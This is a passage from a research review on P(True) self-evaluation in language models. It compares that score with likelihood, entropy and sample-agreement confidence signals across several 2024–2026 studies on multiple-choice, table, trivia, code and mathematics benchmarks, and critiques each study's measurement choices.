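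P(IK) probably did so well on arithmetic because the problems range from simple sums to three-digit products, and most failures can be predicted from the question alone. The same spread of difficulty can raise the AUROC of P(True), which makes AUROC harder to compare between tasks.

The researchers also tried three signals that don't ask the model to judge its answers. The first was the average loss per token on the model's most probable answer, which is higher when the model finds the text less probable. The second was the entropy of 200 sampled answers. The third was the average loss on a text made by joining 30 sampled answers, since repetitive text is easier to predict. All three helped to distinguish TriviaQA questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but the two that rely on sampling worked less well on HumanEval for larger models. These tests classified questions rather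 than individual answers, so they don't show whether any of the signals beats P(True).

In more recent studies, the score also works better on trivia. The ten models in the multilingual study had a mean AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.69 on the multiple-choice examination. The chat models that Xie and colleagues tested tended to do better on TriviaQA than on GSM8K.

### Multiple choice, with and without common misconceptions

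In May 2026, Phalod compared P(True) with the answer's likelihood in five open-weight models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models took two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

Phalod listed the options in a prompt and calculated the average log-probability per token that each model assigned to each option's text. The option with the highest average counted as the model's answer, and the same model then judged it True or False. The answers were therefore not sampled, and a model might have given a different one if it had written freely.

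Two likelihood scores served as baselines. Length-normalized likelihood applies a softmax to the options' average log-probabilities and takes the highest result as the confidence. Summed likelihood does the same with their total log-probabilities. Both come from the calculation that selects the answer, so neither needs the extra pass through the model that P(True) requires.

The two baselines can give different answers. Suppose a two-token option has a total log-probability of −2 and a six-token option has −4.8. Using the totals, the shorter option wins with a confidence of 0.94. The per-token averages are −1 and −0.8, so using those, the longer option wins with a confidence of 0.55.

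The next table gives accuracy and AUROC. The figures for accuracy, the length-normalized score and P(True) are for answers chosen by average likelihood, whereas Phalod evaluated summed likelihood on answers chosen by summed likelihood.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Length-normalized likelihood | P(True), default prompt | P(True), audit prompt | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-Challenge** | | | | | |
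| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.879 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.2% | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.770 | 0.693 |
| Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.693 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 27.9% | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 27.8% | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.489 | 0.533 |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.9% | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.665 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.9% | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.620 | 0.634 |
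| Phi-2 | 46.8% | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.624 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 26.5% | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.372 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 40.1% | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.524 | 0.578 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) was far better than length-normalized likelihood for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 0.33 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37). On TruthfulQA, the same model gained only 0.07 (0.02 to 0.13), and no other model had a clear gain. P(True) was clearly worse than length-normalized likelihood for TinyLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B.

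TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 means it scored the wrong answer above the correct one in about 64% of pairs. Reversing that ranking would have given 0.637, higher than the AUROC of either likelihood score.

The DeepSeek result is harder to interpret. The model answered only 27.8% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options. It was trained to reason before answering, but Phalod took both the answer and the verdict from its immediate probabilities. In the multilingual study, Qwen3-8B's scores became nearly useless when researchers read them this way in reasoning mode, and the same may have happened here.

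The audit prompt differs from the default prompt only in its opening sentence, which presents the task as auditing an answer. It changed AUROC by at most 0.026 on ARC-Challenge. On TruthfulQA, it raised P(True)'s AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620, moving it from below length-normalized likelihood to slightly above.

Summed likelihood is much harder to beat. On TruthfulQA, it had a higher AUROC than P(True) for all five models, with every prompt Phalod tried. The following table gives the share of questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer while keeping its error rate within a limit, if it abstained on the rest.

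| Score | ARC-Challenge, 20% errors | ARC-Challenge, 10% errors | TruthfulQA, 20% errors | TruthfulQA, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized likelihood | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| P(True), default prompt | 66.6% | 46.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Summed likelihood | 67.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% | 11.8% |

P(True) did best on ARC-Challenge at the stricter limit. On TruthfulQA it was almost useless for abstention, despite an AUROC of 0.667, because some of the highest-scoring answers were wrong.

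P(True) may have done well on ARC-Challenge partly because Phalod chose the answers by average likelihood, which divides by answer length. This method picked a wrong option for Qwen2.5-7B on 39.8% of the questions. Summed likelihood was wrong on 23.5% of the four fifths of questions where its confidence was highest. Even if it was wrong on all the others, its overall error rate would be 38.8%. The same calculation shows that summed likelihood also chose better answers for Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of the mistakes that P(True) caught therefore probably came from dividing by length, and the models might not have made them in answers of their own.

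Despite its better ranking, P(True) was less well calibrated than length-normalized likelihood for Qwen2.5-7B. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239 on ARC-Challenge and 0.351 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.166 and 0.123 for length-normalized likelihood.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when comparing lettered options. P(True) instead applies to a single answer, so a familiar misconception can get a high score even if the model would rank the truth above it.

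### Questions about tables

In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) tested five models on questions about data in tables. The questions came from WikiTableQuestions, which uses tables from Wikipedia, and TableBench, a harder test of numerical reasoning, fact checking and data analysis. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, were no longer current when the study appeared in April 2026.

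Voss compared P(True) and verbalized confidence with signals from asking the question several times. Semantic entropy and vote share used five samples at temperature 0.7. In format agreement, a new method, the model answers the question four times at temperature 0, with the same input table in a different format each time (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV). The confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one. The table gives AUROC, with a dash where Voss published no result.

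| Test and model | Verbalized confidence | P(True) | Format agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WikiTableQuestions** | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.523 | 0.568 | 0.737 | 0.753 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.812 | 0.507 | 0.776 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.664 | 0.608 | 0.735 | – |
| **TableBench** | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.697 | 0.624 | 0.776 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.756 | 0.423 | 0.794 | 0.814 |
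| GPT-4o-mini | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.776 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.852 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.723 | 0.768 | – | – |

On questions about tables, signals that compare several answers were clearly better than verbalized confidence and P(True) for most models. Voss concludes that verbalized confidence and P(True) don't work on these questions, but that is too strong for GPT-4o, whose P(True) reached 0.768 on TableBench.

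It is doubtful whether the study measured P(True) in the original sense. Voss describes asking the model "Is your answer correct?" in a second turn and using its "self-assessed probability", but does not mention token probabilities or print the prompt. The score may have been a percentage the model wrote, which would make it verbalized confidence given after the answer.

The Gemini results look especially suspect. On WikiTableQuestions, the mean P(True) was 0.511 and the accuracy was 74.5%, a gap of 0.234. The ECE was only slightly larger, at 0.240, so nearly all the scores must have been below the accuracy. On TableBench, the 95% interval for AUROC was less than half as wide as for Llama, which suggests that most answers had the same score. Both results would make sense if nearly every answer got a score of about 0.5, perhaps because a program assigned that value whenever it couldn't read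 the verdict. In that case, the AUROC of 0.507 would reflect a failed measurement rather than poor judgment.

The comparison with Gemini's verbalized confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.812, has another weakness. Gemini's accuracy was 65.5% in the verbalized confidence test and 74.5% in the P(True) test, so the two tests did not use the same set of answers.

Semantic entropy had almost the same AUROC as vote share on WikiTableQuestions, 0.753 against 0.752 for Llama. The two scores can hardly differ with five samples, because five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes. Both scores rank these combinations in the same order, except that vote share ties some of them.

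Simple facts about the question can also help more than the model's own confidence. Voss fitted a small regression on Llama's verbalized confidence, the table's size and column types, and the question's complexity. This raised AUROC from 0.518 to 0.619, compared with 0.568 for P(True). Fitting the regression requires marked answers, but no further calls to the model.

### Trivia with newer models

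On trivia, a model's stated confidence can do better than agreement among samples. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash the same 99 TriviaQA questions. The models gave a confidence with each answer. For P(True), the researchers asked in a second call for the probability that the answer was correct, and used the number the model reported, not a token probability. For agreement, they drew three more answers and counted how many matched the original. The table gives AUROC.

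| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), reported in a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

DeepSeek made nine mistakes and Claude eight, so moving one mistake from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change AUROC by more than 0.11. The differences between the two self-reports therefore mean little. Both self-reports did better than agreement in both models, but this result also depends on a few answers.

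The score was also sensitive to wording. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again in equivalent words, 4% to 9% of the scores crossed a threshold of 0.8. They also found that string matching had marked several correct answers wrong. Correcting the labels and removing one disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 90.9%.

Smaller models can be much worse at stating their confidence, as Cacioli found with Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA. Before any further training, the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which requires only a single pass, predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.701, better than its stated confidence did.

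Semantic entropy became a standard comparison after Farquhar and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations. Phalod notes that such methods catch some kinds of hallucination but not all. In Cao and colleagues' results, P(True) beat semantic entropy for four of seven models on TriviaQA but for none on Natural Questions, so neither method is consistently better on factual questions.

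### Code, mathematics and medicine

There is little recent evidence about P(True) on code. Voss, Ma and Zhao (2025) found an AUROC of only 0.524 when a model gave a yes/no verdict on SQL queries. Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024) found that rescaling the probability the model gave the query worked better than asking the model to check it.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) reports a strong negative correlation between uncertainty and the correctness of generated programs. It measures uncertainty with entropy and mutual information rather than by asking the model to judge its own programs. Varied but correct programs can make a model look uncertain, which was the problem with entropy on HumanEval in 2022. Grouping programs that behave alike would prevent this.

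In mathematics, P(True) is somewhat useful, as the GSM8K results show, but written confidence can be almost useless. Woo and colleagues had 13 models choose between two of their own solutions or answers, on tests that included mathematics, common misconceptions and commonsense questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was only 0.005 higher when the choice agreed with the judges than when it didn't, and in 21 of the 52 combinations of model and test, it was lower.

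The closest result for medicine is the earlier BioASQ one, where a simpler version of semantic entropy beat P(True). BioASQ contains biomedical questions, not decisions about patients, so the result doesn't show how either score would work in a clinic.

### Is checking easier than producing an answer?

If so, P(True) should do best where answers are easiest to check. Some results fit this. For example, the largest Qwen2 model gained far more from checking its sudoku solutions than from checking its answers to factual questions.

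This idea also helps explain the poor results on tables. Voss classified 883 of the roughly 2,000 WikiTableQuestions items as counting or adding. To verify that 37 women competed in an event, a model has to count them again, and it can't write down its working when it gives its verdict in one token. Judging an SQL query is similar, since the model has to work out what the query would return.

But it doesn't explain why P(True) works well on trivia. Without looking it up, a model can check who recorded a song only by remembering. Recognizing a name may be easier than recalling it, but recognition isn't a procedure for checking.

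In Song and colleagues' mathematics tests, the Qwen2 models gained no clear advantage from reasoning before giving a single verdict. This suggests that the lack of room to work through the problem was not the main difficulty.

### Do the errors vary or repeat?

Some errors are chance slips that a model makes in one sample but not in the next. Others come from stable false beliefs. Slips should be easier for the model to detect, because they contradict what it knows.

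TruthfulQA fits this explanation well. A model that has learned a common misconception is likely to choose it and then rate it as correct, which could be why TinyLlama scored its wrong answers higher than its correct ones. *The Confidence Manifold* found that agreement among samples was also a poor signal of correctness on TruthfulQA.

The results on tables don't fit the idea that slips are easy to detect. Semantic entropy ranked answers well there, so many of the wrong answers must have changed from one sample to another. If such slips were easy to detect, P(True) should have caught them too, but for most models it did so poorly. Doubts about the measurement weaken this evidence.

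The trivia results of Meyer and colleagues contain the opposite exception, errors that recurred but still got low scores. DeepSeek made nine mistakes and repeated four of them in all three additional samples. AUROC is the share of correct answers that score higher than a given mistake, averaged over all mistakes. DeepSeek's AUROC was 0.920, so the shares for its nine mistakes add up to 8.28. The other five mistakes can contribute at most 5, which leaves at least 3.28 for the four repeated ones. On average, then, at least 82% of the correct answers scored higher than a repeated mistake. The same calculation gives at least 84% for the two mistakes that Claude repeated every time.

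A few identical samples are weak evidence of a stable belief. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.7, three more samples will all repeat it 34% of the time. The model may still assign considerable probability to another answer, and P(True) can reflect that uncertainty.

### Is the answer short enough for one verdict?

P(True) gives a long answer a single score, even if only part of the answer is right. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write biographies of 20 people, each with five claims, and give a confidence for every claim. They could settle 88 of the claims using Wikipedia, and 83 of those were correct. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, only about 75% of five-claim biographies would be entirely correct. A low score for a whole biography wouldn't show which claim to check.

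The separate confidences averaged 0.919 for supported claims and 0.830 for contradicted ones, with an AUROC of 0.884. The AUROC depends on only five contradicted claims. A judge model had marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those labels when they checked them.

Answer length could explain the 2022 finding that a list of samples helped less on word problems and code than on tasks with short answers. It can't explain the failures on tables or TruthfulQA, where answers are usually short. Long answers don't always cause trouble either, since Taubenfeld and colleagues got their best within-question result from a model that judged whole written solutions on GSM8K.

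The number of separate claims in an answer may affect self-evaluation more than the number of words. A solution to a word problem has many steps, but its final result is either right or wrong. Summaries have no single result to judge, which may be why PaLM-2 was close to guessing when it evaluated its own summaries in tests by Ren and colleagues.
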